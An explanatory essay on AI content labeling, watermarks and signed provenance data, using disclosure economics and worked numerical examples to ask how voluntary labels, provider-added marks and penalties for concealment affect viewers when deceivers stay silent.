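# AI content labeling when only honest actors comply

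## AI labels, hidden marks and signatures, and the economics of disclosure

An AI label is a visible notice that AI made or altered a piece of content. TikTok began letting users label their own AI-made posts in September 2023, and Meta began labeling AI content in May 2024. By then, image, video and voice generators could produce material that most people could not tell from a photograph or a recording. Platforms apply some labels automatically and rely on the person posting to add others.

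Suppose two people use AI to make realistic pictures of a flooded street. One is an illustrator who needs hers for a short story. When she uploads it, she ticks the box declaring AI use, and the platform puts a small notice on her post. The other is a fraudster collecting money for a fake relief fund. He leaves the box unticked, and his picture appears above a donation link, looking like a news photograph. Viewers who see both posts find an AI notice only on the harmless picture.

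### From creation to screen

*AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026) describes four steps between the image generator and the viewer of an advertisement: creation, declaration, detection and display. These steps apply just as well to ordinary posts.

The provider, the company that supplies the AI system, controls the creation stage. Many providers now add a hidden mark at this stage, a machine-readable sign of AI origin that the viewer does not see. Google embeds a watermark called SynthID. Other tools attach data in the format of Content Credentials, the main open standard for recording where a file came from (also known as C2PA, after the coalition behind it). The illustrator's picture probably carries a mark of this kind even if she never thinks about it. The fraudster can look for a tool that doesn't add one. *Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024) points out that if a developer releases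 a model openly, anyone can run it on their own machine, and the developer cannot see or control what it generates.

It is up to posters to declare AI content. TikTok gives them a switch for this, but the company had trouble deciding when to require it, according to the Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*. TikTok decided to require it for realistic content but not for cartoon-style images, Fortune (2024) reported. Instagram has been testing an optional tag that lets people identify themselves as AI creators.

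The platform looks for marks that the generator left in the file, and it may also run classifiers, which are models trained to recognize traces of AI generation. When TikTok (2024) began reading Content Credentials, it could immediately label pictures made with other companies' tools, but only if those tools had written the data. TikTok (2026) acknowledged that such labels may disappear when somebody edits a file elsewhere or uploads it again, and announced a second layer, an invisible watermark that only TikTok can read. Even a fraudster who used a mainstream tool can easily avoid a label based on Content Credentials by taking a screenshot, which creates a new file without the attached data. The platform must then rely on its classifiers and any watermark it can read.

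Platforms also decide whether to display a label, how to word it, and where to put it. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, the company applies its "AI info" label when it detects industry-standard indicators or when the poster discloses AI use. If the signals suggest that AI only modified the content, Meta puts the label in the post's options menu instead of on the post itself. The label originally read "Made with AI", and in 2024 it appeared on real photographs that photographers had retouched with tools such as Adobe's Generative Fill. The photographers complained, and Meta changed the wording within about two months.

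### Watermarks, metadata and signatures

A file can have a label without a watermark, or a watermark without a label, though people often use the two words interchangeably. An AI label is a notice meant for people. A hidden mark is read by software, and viewers learn of it only if a platform detects it and decides to show a notice. Rijo cites guidance from the Austrian branch of the online advertising association IAB that neither SynthID nor Content Credentials data counts on its own as the visible label that some advertisements need.

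One of the two kinds of hidden mark is the watermark, which sits in the content itself, in the pixels, the sound or the choice of words. Srinivasan explains the statistical version with loaded dice. A generator uses random numbers to choose among possible responses, and the provider biases those choices according to a secret scheme so that certain outputs come up slightly more often than they otherwise would. To check a file, the provider's detector calculates how likely the pattern would be by chance. The lower that probability, the stronger the evidence that this provider's model made the file. The method depends on the model having choices, so a children's story is easier to watermark than computer code, and a recitation of the Declaration of Independence leaves no room for a watermark. Each developer can build a detector only for its own watermark, so a negative result from Google's detector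 does not rule out other companies' generators.

Metadata, the other kind of hidden mark, is information stored in the file alongside the content, such as the date and camera model in a digital photograph. It can hold far more detail than a watermark, but it is much easier to lose. An edit, an upload or a screenshot can remove it without changing how the picture looks.

A signature is cryptographically protected data attached to a file. It records which person or device made the file and how it was edited. Software first computes a hash, a short string of characters that depends on every bit of the content. The signer then uses a secret key to seal the hash together with the record, and anyone with the matching public key can check the seal. If someone changes a pixel or a line of the record, the check fails. Fortune uses the usual term for this, "tamper-evident," which means that changes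 can be detected, but someone can still delete the record.

Signatures and hidden marks overlap in Content Credentials because the standard works for files of any origin. An image generator can attach a signed record that AI made the picture, and some cameras can attach one when they take a photo. A single file might carry a watermark, signed metadata and a visible label.

### AI-made and untrue are different things

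When TikTok introduced automatic labels in 2024, its executive Adam Presser told ABC News that people should "have that ability to understand what fact is and what is fiction." This conflates whether AI made the content with whether what the content conveys is true.

AI labels, hidden marks and signatures bear only on an image's origin, which does not determine whether the image misleads. The illustrator's picture is AI-made but misleads nobody, because it accompanies a story. An image generator can also produce an accurate diagram of a heart valve. If the fraudster had used a real photograph of a different flood from ten years ago, the appeal would have been just as false without any AI. A signature can establish that a certain camera took a picture on a certain day, but not that the caption is honest.

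Viewers still have reasons to care about origin, because a photograph is evidence that something happened in front of a lens and a generated picture is not. When the whole point of a picture is that the event took place, as with a flood picture above a donation link, knowing that AI generated it nearly settles whether it is true, but this doesn't hold for most other pictures.

### Used cars and adverse selection

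Economists have studied the viewer's difficulty since *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) described as probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information. In Akerlof's example, the owner of a used car learns over time whether it is good or a "lemon", but a buyer cannot tell. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price, which is too low for the good ones, so owners of good cars keep them.

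In his numerical example, cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly over that range, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car could therefore be sold at a price that benefits both sides. But suppose the going price is $1,000. Only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell, so the average car on offer is worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer. Buyers will not pay $1,000 for that. If the price drops to $750, owners of the better cars stop selling, the average value to owners falls to $375, and the average car is worth only about $560 to a buyer. At any price, the average car on offer is worth less than that price to a buyer, so no cars are sold.

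This is adverse selection, in which people cannot tell good from bad, so the good are undervalued and withdraw. Akerlof concluded from it that the damage a cheat does includes both the money he takes from his victims and the honest business that disappears because buyers have grown wary of everyone.

Online, people usually give belief or attention rather than money. When a news photographer's picture of a real flood appears next to a fraudster's fake, a viewer who cannot tell them apart gives both the same middling trust, which is less than hers deserves. The analogy with Akerlof's market is loose in places, because his buyers know the average quality of what is on sale, while hardly anyone knows what share of the pictures in a feed is fake. A salaried photographer also will not quit because strangers doubt her. The analogy still shows why concealment by some people can reduce trust in others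 who have concealed nothing.

Akerlof also listed institutions that arise to counter the problem, including guarantees, brand names and professional licences. A newspaper's reputation serves as a brand name. Guarantees led to the next piece of theory.

### Unraveling

Suppose five people are selling used cars worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000 to a buyer. Only the sellers know which is which, but each can attach a free warranty that proves the car's value. If nobody does, a buyer will pay the average, $3,000. The sellers of the two best cars can get more than that with warranties, so they offer them. The three cars without one are now worth $2,000 on average, so the owner of the $3,000 car offers a warranty too. The remaining two average $1,500, so the owner of the $2,000 car does the same. Only the worst car has no warranty, and buyers can infer that it is worth $1,000.

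Economists call this unraveling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that it can happen without competing sellers. He imagined a seller with a closed box holding up to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet or be vague but may not lie. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are six. The buyer always assumes the worst that is consistent with the statement, so the seller may as well tell the whole truth.

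Sellers can easily guarantee some facts, such as a diamond's weight, because the buyer can weigh the stone and return it if it is too light. How well a car is built is much harder to prove. Grossman argued that the seller can instead promise to pay if the car breaks down, which costs little if the car is sound and a lot if it is defective. Buyers will then suspect any seller who offers less than full cover.

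Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but cannot falsify it. In equilibrium the buyer treats missing data with "extreme skepticism", and the salesman discloses everything. Milgrom also considered a case that resembles a crowded feed, in which the buyer can take in only a few facts. The salesman then picks the most favorable ones and leaves out the rest.

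The result depends on conditions, and three of them matter most here.

- **The good fact can be proved.** Grossman and Milgrom both rule out lying. A caption reading "this is a real photo" proves nothing, since the fraudster can type it too.
- **Proof is cheap.** Grossman warned that his theorem fails when disclosure is costly. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the research, explain that with a cost only sellers above some threshold of quality bother. They suggest this is why highly ranked hospitals advertise their rankings and average ones keep quiet.
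- **The audience reads silence skeptically.** Buyers have to notice that something is missing, know that the seller could have supplied it, and draw the unflattering conclusion. Often they do not. In a laboratory game, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that senders disclosed favorable information and held back unfavorable information, and that many receivers were not skeptical enough about the gap unless they got repeated feedback.

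Unraveling gives people a reason to disclose favorable facts but not unfavorable ones. Where viewers put more trust in pictures that came from a camera, the favorable fact is that a camera took the picture, and the illustrator who ticked the box disclosed the opposite. She may lose nothing, because her readers do not expect a photograph. Ticking the box would defeat the fraudster's deception, and the theory gives him no reason to do it. He is in difficulty only if viewers treat a picture without proof of origin as probably fake, which they cannot sensibly do until genuine photographers have an easy way to prove where their pictures came from.

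Writers on AI labeling fall into three camps. The first holds that voluntary labels fail because only honest people apply them. The second holds that marking synthetic content works if it is enforced, through hidden marks that providers add and penalties for concealment. The third would instead sign authentic content, so that viewers learn to look for proof that a file is genuine.

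## The case that voluntary labels fail when deceivers stay silent

On 15 June 2025, two days into a twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted a video of heavily damaged buildings. Text across it read "Live now" and named the Israeli city of Haifa. The footage closely resembled a TikTok video that the news agency Agence France-Presse identified as AI-generated. The post had no AI label and drew more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but Meta did not review it and no fact-checker rated it.

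The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, described how voluntary labeling can fail in *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* (2026). A Facebook video could get the standard AI notice only if the poster declared AI use or someone escalated the post to Meta's policy staff, and such escalations were rare. The board called this system "overly dependent on self-disclosure." Someone who passes off invented war footage as news has no reason to disclose anything, and critics of voluntary labels expect deceivers everywhere to stay silent.

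### What the critics object to

In *AI Watermarking Won't Curb Disinformation* (2024), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, Jacob Hoffman-Andrews argued that states can build their own generators and that a state-sponsored campaign "is unlikely to be so polite as to watermark its output." A month later, Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh (2024) gave a similar warning in *In Transparency We Trust?*, a report published by the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser: "malicious actors can and will choose not to label content." Their warning concerned mandatory labels, so the objection also applies to a legal duty that nobody enforces.

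The essay *Why watermarking deepfakes is useless, and what we should do instead* compares labeling laws to a rule that all fake money must have the word "fake" printed on it. The comparison fits deceivers, because a counterfeiter profits only if people think his notes are real, so he is the person least likely to obey. It fits AI content in general poorly, since most people who use AI aren't trying to deceive anyone. Stage money is a closer comparison for the illustrator's flood picture. Plain markings on prop notes prevent honest mix-ups, and nobody expects them to stop a counterfeiter.

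Few of these writers oppose labels themselves. The money essay supports stating when content is AI-generated, as a way to "avoid misunderstandings", and objects only to expecting this to stop bad actors. Hoffman-Andrews likewise allows that watermarks may help people understand reshared content when nobody means to deceive. As an example of how reshared content can lose its label, Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh describe how one of Donald Trump's sons reposted an AI-made picture of his father walking in front of a large crowd, without the original note that it was synthetic. They rate visible labels "low" and machine-readable marks "fair" on a scale they admit is subjective. They object to relying on the poster's good will, and want mandatory duties that fall mainly on whoever generates the content.

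The photographer Alex Cooke criticizes Instagram's optional "AI creator" tag in Fstoppers' *Instagram's Optional AI Labels Are Worse Than No Labels at All* (2026). "A label a liar can decline is not a safeguard," he writes. Cooke thinks that once viewers learn that AI content carries a badge, they start to read a missing badge as a sign that a picture is real, so a fake without one gains trust it didn't have before. He would accept labels that were mandatory and verifiable.

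Lisinska and Castro (2024), in *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short*, start from similar facts but recommend the opposite policy. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, they note that the absence of a watermark is no assurance that a person made something. They conclude that governments should not mandate AI labels and should instead encourage voluntary labels on all content, whether or not AI made it. They argue that a missing label does little damage on a harmless picture, but on a harmful one it can mislead people who rely on labels. So even the critics disagree about what a label is for. A voluntary label can do a lot if its purpose is to prevent confusion among people of good faith, but the case against it concerns deception.

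### Why silence does not give the deceiver away

Unraveling exposes people who stay silent only if the person with the best fact can prove it, as the owner of the $5,000 car could with his warranty. In a feed, photographers would have to offer the proof, but Cooke points out that Instagram gives them no way to do so, because it has no "made with a camera" label. That would explain why the Haifa poster's silence did not expose him.

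Suppose the five owners with cars worth $1,000 to $5,000 cannot offer warranties. They can show only an inspector's certificate that a car has a serious defect, and only the two worst cars qualify for one. If nobody shows a certificate, a buyer pays the average, $3,000. The owner of the $2,000 car would lose $1,000 by showing his, and the owner of the $1,000 car would lose $2,000, so both keep quiet and nothing unravels. Now suppose the owner of the $2,000 car is honest, shows his certificate anyway and gets $2,000. The four remaining cars are worth $3,250 on average, so the owner of the worst car gets $250 more because the other owner was honest.

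To a viewer who wants a photograph, an AI label is like the defect certificate. Only people who used AI can truthfully apply it, and it lowers what they get for the image. People who didn't use AI have no equivalent. A photographer can write "I did not use AI" in a caption, but she can't produce evidence of something that didn't happen. Cooke mentions contest judges who disqualified real photographs because they suspected AI.

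This exception to unraveling dates to a 1985 paper by Ronald Dye, according to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019). In Dye's model, a sender may have no evidence and cannot prove that she has none, so a receiver who hears nothing can't tell whether she is hiding something or has nothing to show. As *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) recounts, senders with bad evidence stay silent to pass for better senders who have no evidence. The photographer is in the position of Dye's sender with nothing to show, and the fraudster can pass for her by not labeling.

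Viewers could still treat every unlabeled picture as synthetic. How often they would be wrong depends on what share of unlabeled pictures are real.

### A feed of 1,000 posts

Suppose a feed has 1,000 posts. AI made 400 of them, and 40 of those are meant to deceive. If honest AI users label 75% of their 360 posts and deceivers label none of theirs, 270 posts are labeled. The 730 unlabeled posts are 600 real ones, 90 honest AI-made ones, and all 40 deceptive ones.

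| In the unlabeled pool | Nobody labels | Honest users label 75% | Honest users label 100% | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of posts | 1,000 | 730 | 640 | N × u |
| Share that is synthetic | 40% | 17.8% | 6.25% | s × (1 − (1 − d)h) / u |
| Share that is deceptive | 4% | 5.5% | 6.25% | s × d / u |
| Deceptive share of the synthetic posts | 10% | 31% | 100% | d / (1 − (1 − d)h) |

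In the formulas, N is the number of posts, s is the share of posts that are synthetic (here 0.4), d is the share of synthetic posts that are deceptive (0.1), and h is the share of their synthetic posts that honest AI users label. The share of unlabeled posts is u = 1 − s(1 − d)h.

A missing label is good evidence that a post is not synthetic. Of every 730 unlabeled posts, only 130 (17.8%) are AI-generated, compared with 40% of all posts before anyone labeled. If every honest actor labels, the share of unlabeled posts that are AI-generated drops to about 6%.

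But a missing label is poor evidence that a post is honest. All 40 deceptive posts are in the unlabeled pool, and because the pool is smaller than the whole feed, they make up a larger share of it. That share rises as more honest users label their synthetic posts. When all of them do, every synthetic post left in the pool is deceptive, and viewers who have learned to relax about unlabeled pictures are less wary of those posts.

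None of the 270 labeled posts in this feed deceives anyone, because only honest AI users apply the label. A viewer worried about being cheated should therefore trust a labeled post more than an unlabeled one, though few people would read an AI notice that way.

These numbers are also the best reply to Cooke. The rise in deceptive posts, from 4% to 5.5%, is small next to the fall in synthetic ones. Voluntary labels greatly help viewers who mainly want to know whether they are looking at a photograph. They slightly harm viewers who want to know whether they are being cheated, and only if those viewers take a missing label as a sign of honesty. Voluntary labels are worse than none only if many viewers make that mistake and trust unlabeled posts much more because of it. Researchers have tested in experiments whether they do.

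Viewers also can't work out the right amount of trust, because they don't know s, d or h. In a laboratory game run by Jin and colleagues, senders held a secret number from 1 to 5 and could report it or say nothing. Receivers made better guesses about the silent senders when told what fraction of senders had reported each number, but not when told the average reported number. The equivalent for a feed would be a published labeling rate for honest and deceptive AI posts, which a platform could calculate only if it could find the unlabeled ones.

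The reply gets weaker as AI content becomes more common. If AI made 900 of the 1,000 posts, 40 were still deceptive, and every honest user labeled, 860 posts would carry a notice and 140 would not. Of those 140, 40 (29%) would be deceptive, so readers would have good reason to suspect any unlabeled post, including the 100 photographs.

Real posts can also deceive, although the example assumes they don't. An old photograph of a different flood can mislead people without any AI. If 30 of the 600 real posts are deceptive too, the feed starts with 70 deceptive posts, or 7%, and at 75% compliance they make up 9.6% of the unlabeled pool. The share rises by the same proportion as before because the pool shrinks by the same amount. But even if everyone used AI labels honestly, the labels would cover only 40 of the 70 deceptive posts, and the other 30 would look like any other photograph.

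The argument also assumes that labels are accurate. In *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of how creators disclose AI use, one creator chose "audio cleanup" as the technique for three posts that contained only images. The study found no proof of intent to deceive in records like this, but it describes how a deceiver could gain credibility through partial disclosure, by declaring a minor object removal on a picture that AI had made from scratch.

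### When the honest stop labeling

Even honest users may stop labeling if it loses them viewers. Cooke observes that even if Instagram does not reduce the reach of tagged accounts, viewers tired of low-quality AI content may scroll past the tag, which hurts the person who disclosed. In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026) model a creator's choice when viewers value labeled content less and the platform's detector misses some unlabeled AI content, which gives creators a reason to conceal. *Unspectacular Feed* raises the same concern about accurate disclosure. Researchers have measured this penalty, but the argument requires only that it be large enough to put off some honest users.

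Suppose the share of honest AI posts with a label falls from 75% to 25%. Only 90 posts then carry a label, and the unlabeled pool grows to 910, of which 34% are synthetic and 4.4% deceptive. If honest users stop labeling altogether, the feed is 40% synthetic and 4% deceptive, the same as without labels.

The two stages therefore do different kinds of damage. While honest people comply, a missing label is strong evidence of a picture's origin but wrongly suggests honesty. As they stop, it becomes weaker evidence of origin, and the share of unlabeled posts that are deceptive falls. The worst period may come in between, if viewers who learned that unlabeled pictures are mostly photographs keep assuming so after it stops being true. They would then be wrong about 34% or 40% of unlabeled posts instead of 18%.

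Akerlof's account of the used-car market partly applies here. The owner of a lemon can sell it without lying about it, just as a deceiver can hide his use of AI by leaving a box unticked. Akerlof also observed that the return on good quality goes mostly to the whole group of sellers whose average it raises. Similarly, a photographer who captions her pictures carefully makes unlabeled pictures in general a little more trustworthy, which also benefits the deceiver.

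The collapse of his market does not carry over, because the photographers stay in the feed. Only honest AI users leave the unlabeled pool, by labeling their content, and they return when the disadvantages of labeling become too great. Through this process, people can lose at most the information in the labels and any trust they misplaced while the labels seemed to work.

Labeled posts are a closer match for Akerlof's used-car market. Lisinska and Castro imagine a well-researched, accurate report that readers refuse to trust because of its AI label. If viewers distrust all labeled content equally, people who make careful work lose more by labeling it than people who make careless work, so they have more reason to stop. The remaining labeled content is then worse on average, which gives viewers better grounds for distrusting it. This would be adverse selection in Akerlof's sense, with careful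 creators withdrawing their labels as owners of good used cars withdraw their cars from sale. This prediction would fail if enough people label out of principle or because their employers require it.

### Tools that add no mark

Hidden marks don't require the poster to do anything, because the provider adds them. But the poster still chooses the provider, and a deceiver who knows that a tool marks its output can use one that does not.

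*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) tested 50 widely used image generators and found that only 19, or 38%, added a machine-readable mark to at least some of their images. A deceiver could choose from the other 31. Eight of the ten companies that offered their own models through their own products added marks, compared with two of the ten systems tested on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models.

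MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?* (2026) reported in August that the EU's AI Act now requires AI companies to make their output detectable, and that the major ones had all signed the accompanying voluntary code. Honest people mostly use the popular tools, so more of their output will be marked automatically. In the 1,000-post feed, suppose that 95% of honest AI posts now carry a mark that platforms turn into a label, and that all the deceivers have moved to unmarked tools. Of the 58 unmarked synthetic posts, 40 (69%) are deceptive. In the Council on Foreign Relations article *Beyond Watermarks* (2024), Kevin Klyman and Renée DiResta warn that propagandists will have an incentive to develop models without watermarks, so that people believe the output is real. Understanding AI's *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill*,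 a commentary on a California watermarking bill, describes the same danger as a "false sense of security."

Not every deceiver will take the trouble to evade labels, however. Klyman and DiResta think watermarking is worth pursuing because it adds friction for the average user and will probably reduce the volume of manipulative content, though it barely deters sophisticated adversaries. Experts interviewed for a Wilson Center publication similarly distinguished the average person, who may find a watermark hard to remove, from the motivated attacker.

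The unlabeled pool contains a smaller share of deception than the whole feed only if deceptive posts get labeled more often than posts in general. This never happens with voluntary labels, because deceivers label nothing. In the example, if 95% of honest AI posts carry marks, the pool has a smaller share of deception than the feed once 15 of the 40 deceivers use a tool that marks its output and leave the mark in place. People who make a fake on impulse with whatever app is on their phone might well reach that share, but an organized campaign would not.

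## The case for marking synthetic content and punishing concealment

A man earns a little from views on his travel page. He posts an AI-generated picture of a beach because it takes a minute to make and is prettier than one he could photograph. He doesn't intend to defraud anyone, but he leaves the AI box unticked because he thinks labeled posts get fewer views. If hiding his use of AI became riskier or more trouble than admitting it, he would probably admit it. The fraudster with the flood picture can't admit that it is AI-generated, because his appeal would stop working.

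Supporters of marking think that much undisclosed AI content comes from people like the travel page's owner, who want views or want to save effort. They want AI providers to put a hidden mark in whatever their tools make, so that disclosure doesn't depend on users ticking a box, and they want platforms or regulators to punish people who conceal AI use. Marking only some tools' output still helps, because it makes deceit harder.

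### Marks that posters do not choose

Since August 2026, Anthropic has marked the text and files that its new Claude models generate. The EU's AI Act now requires providers to do this and separately requires deployers to disclose, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*. Users cannot turn off the text watermark. It applies outside Europe too, because Anthropic does not yet have a durable way to limit it by region, according to the company's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Claude also attaches Content Credentials to image files. Anthropic has since been adding marks to older models, and *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that support them.

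Claude's text watermark differs slightly from the loaded dice that Srinivasan describes. When several words would do equally well, the watermark chooses among them using a number computed from a secret key and the few preceding words. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi in place of dice. The moves look random to the players, but anyone who knows pi can check the record of the game afterwards.

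Anthropic adapted the method from Google's SynthID-Text, which *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes as a tournament. The model draws several candidate words, the key gives each one a score, and the candidate with the highest score wins. Suppose the key scores half of all words 1 and half 0, and the model draws two different candidates each time. Words in unmarked text score 1 half the time. The winner scores 1 unless both candidates score 0, so it scores 1 three times in four. Over 200 choices, unmarked text would score about 100 and marked text about 150, a gap that luck would almost never produce. Over ten choices, the scores would be about 5 and 7.5, a difference luck could easily explain, so short passages are hard to check.

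Google began using SynthID in 2023 and had marked over 100 billion images and videos with it by May 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Other companies have adopted it too, including OpenAI, which added it to images in May 2026 and to audio in July, according to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Anyone can now upload an image, video or audio file to check for marks from Google and several partners, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*.

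Before these marks existed, the travel page's owner could hide his use of AI by doing nothing. If his generator adds SynthID, he has to find one that doesn't or damage the mark, and taking a screenshot may not be enough. He used AI to save an afternoon, so having to spend an hour looking for a way around the mark may well put him off.

But a mark deters people only if someone can read it, and few people can read the marks in text. Anthropic offers its text detector to eligible organizations such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, but its examples do not include social media platforms. Its free public tool, *Check if a file was made with Claude*, reads Content Credentials but does not check text. On six of the 19 models, text may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes settings such as temperature, which controls how varied the word choice is. Southern (2026) reports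 in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that OpenAI marks ChatGPT text only in the EU and lets developers elsewhere opt in.

Marking by default also affects people with nothing to hide. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up, translate or format their own drafts could end up with text marked as AI-generated. Anthropic says the watermark attaches only to words that Claude chooses, so light proofreading leaves almost nothing to detect. A translation, though, carries the full mark. A platform that punished everyone who posted marked text without a label would punish a woman who had used Claude to translate her own essay. Massin (2026) also worries, in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, about Google's decision to join the voluntary code on marking, that too many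 notices could make the useful ones easy to miss.

### Three choices for a creator

Wu and colleagues built a model that can be used to work out how large a penalty would make the travel page's owner label his beaches. In the model, a platform requires creators to label AI content and runs an imperfect detector to catch those who don't. Each creator makes one post and can make it without AI, use AI and disclose it, or use AI and conceal it. The platform sets its penalty first, then creators choose, and then viewers respond to what they see.

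| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v | Quality of an AI-made post, where a human-made post is 1 | 1 |
| c | Cost of making a post without AI | 0.5 |
| δ | Share of that cost that remains with AI | 0.5 |
| r | Platform's commission on revenue | 0.3 |
| f | Share of its value that a post keeps when viewers know AI made it | Varies from 0 to 1 |
| β | Chance that the detector classifies a post correctly | 0.6 |
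| k | Share of the remaining value that a post keeps when viewers learn that the creator hid AI use | 0.8 |
| p | Penalty when the platform catches a creator concealing, in units of quality | The platform chooses |

Wu and colleagues call f a discount, but a high f means a small loss. The value of f differs between creators because their audiences differ. The illustrator's readers hardly mind AI, so her f is close to 1, while a news photographer's f is close to 0. In the model, creators are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The penalty p can stand for lower visibility, lost advertising income, removal of the post or action against the account.

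A creator's payoff is her share of the revenue minus her costs:

- **No AI:** (1 − r) − c
- **Disclosed AI:** (1 − r)fv − δc
- **Concealed AI:** (1 − r)[β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc

A creator's payoff for concealing AI use depends on whether the platform catches him. With probability β it does, and he suffers the audience's dislike of AI (f), its dislike of concealment (k) and the penalty (p). Otherwise, viewers take the post for human work and give it its full value, v.

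With the example's numbers, a creator earns 0.20 without AI, 0.7f − 0.25 by using AI and disclosing it, and 0.336f + 0.03 − 0.42p by using AI and concealing it. These formulas give the following results for three creators.

| Payoff | News photographer (f = 0.2) | Travel page's owner (f = 0.6) | Illustrator (f = 0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Disclosed AI | −0.11 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
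| Concealed AI, no penalty | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Concealed AI, penalty of 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

Without a penalty, the photographer does best with her camera, the illustrator does best by disclosing her AI use, and the travel page's owner does best by concealing it. Among all creators, 51% use no AI (f below about 0.51), 26% use it and conceal it (f between about 0.51 and 0.77), and 23% use it and disclose it (f above about 0.77). Over half of AI users therefore conceal it.

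A penalty of about 0.11, or 11% of the value of a human-made post, ends concealment. The hardest creator to deter has an f of about 0.64, because his two honest options, using his camera and disclosing AI, would each earn him only 0.20. Concealing earns him 0.246, so the penalty has to take 0.046 from him. Each unit of penalty costs him 0.42 on average (his 70% share of revenue times the 60% chance that the platform catches him), and 0.046 divided by 0.42 is about 0.11. About half of the former concealers then give up AI, including the travel page's owner, and the other half disclose it.

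| Platform's policy | No AI | AI, not disclosed | AI, disclosed | AI share of posts left unlabeled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No disclosure rule | 40% | 60% | 0% | 37% |
| Rule without a penalty | 51% | 26% | 23% | 17% |
| Rule with a penalty of 0.11 | 64% | 0% | 36% | 0% |

The last column includes only the AI posts that the detector misses, since the platform labels the ones it catches. Even the rule without a penalty cuts the share of these posts by more than half, because creators know that viewers will think less of them if the platform exposes them.

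Better detection can replace the penalty altogether. If β rose from 0.6 to about 0.74, nobody in the example would conceal even with p at zero. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that leading detectors often score below 80%, and hidden marks are one way to improve on that. Marks and penalties work better together than either does alone, because a creator weighs the penalty by his chance of getting caught.

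### When a platform would want the rule

In the example, the platform's revenue is about 5% higher with the rule and its penalty than with no rule. AI halves creators' costs, but the platform takes a cut of their revenue and none of their savings. Without a rule, some creators switch to AI because it is cheaper, even though their audiences value the result less, and the platform loses commission. The rule prevents some of this switching.

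More generally, Wu and colleagues find that a platform gains from requiring disclosure only when AI's quality and its cost savings are both moderate. In the example, if the other numbers stay fixed, the platform gains when AI quality is between about 0.64 and 1.36. Below that range nobody uses AI, and above it AI posts are so good that the platform loses more by discouraging them than it gains from the rule.

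The platform's best penalty also changes as AI content improves. It rises from 0.11 at quality 1, just enough to end concealment, to 0.31 at quality 1.3, then stays there even though it no longer deters everyone. At quality 1.5, ending concealment would take a penalty of about 0.44, and 21% of creators conceal their AI use at the platform's preferred 0.31. Above a quality of about 1.88, the best penalty is zero. Nobody then makes posts without AI, and 77% of creators conceal it while 23% disclose it. The platform limits the penalty because it shares the loss whenever it exposes a popular post. Once AI content is good enough, even a more accurate detector lowers the platform's profit.

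A platform free to choose would have dropped the rule at 1.36, long before the best penalty reached zero. The zero penalty therefore applies to a platform that the law forces to keep a disclosure rule, and that platform would stop enforcing it. So the model supports having a regulator set penalties more than leaving enforcement to platforms.

The rule lowers creators' total profit in every case Wu and colleagues consider, by about 11% at quality 1. Without the rule, a creator who uses AI gets an AI label only if the detector catches him. With it, he must accept the label, run a greater risk by concealing his use of AI, or go back to working without AI, which is more expensive. Creators who never used AI earn 0.20 either way.

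### Viewers who never grow suspicious

The rule should benefit the photographer because it removes every AI-made post from the unlabeled pool, which includes her pictures. She gains nothing in the model because viewers give every unlabeled post its full value, whether 37% of the pool is AI-made or none of it is. The model therefore leaves out the issue at the center of the dispute over voluntary labels, which is whether unlabeled AI-made posts reduce the value viewers give to other unlabeled posts.

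Suppose instead that viewers judged her pictures by the average unlabeled post and valued AI-made news pictures at 0.2. With no rule, they would value her work at about 0.70 (0.63 × 1 + 0.37 × 0.2). Her share of the revenue would be 0.49, less than her costs of 0.50, so she would stop, just as owners of good cars leave the market in Akerlof's model. An enforced rule would restore the full value of her work. In this respect the model understates the case for enforcement, and creators as a group might not lose.

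The error could also be in the opposite direction. People can draw an inference from a missing label, as *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out, and may trust unlabeled content more because other content has labels. If a labeling rule made viewers value unlabeled posts 10% more, then under the same equations 26% of creators would disclose AI use instead of 36%, even with a penalty that ended concealment. More creators would work without AI, but any fake that went unlabeled would also be valued 10% more.

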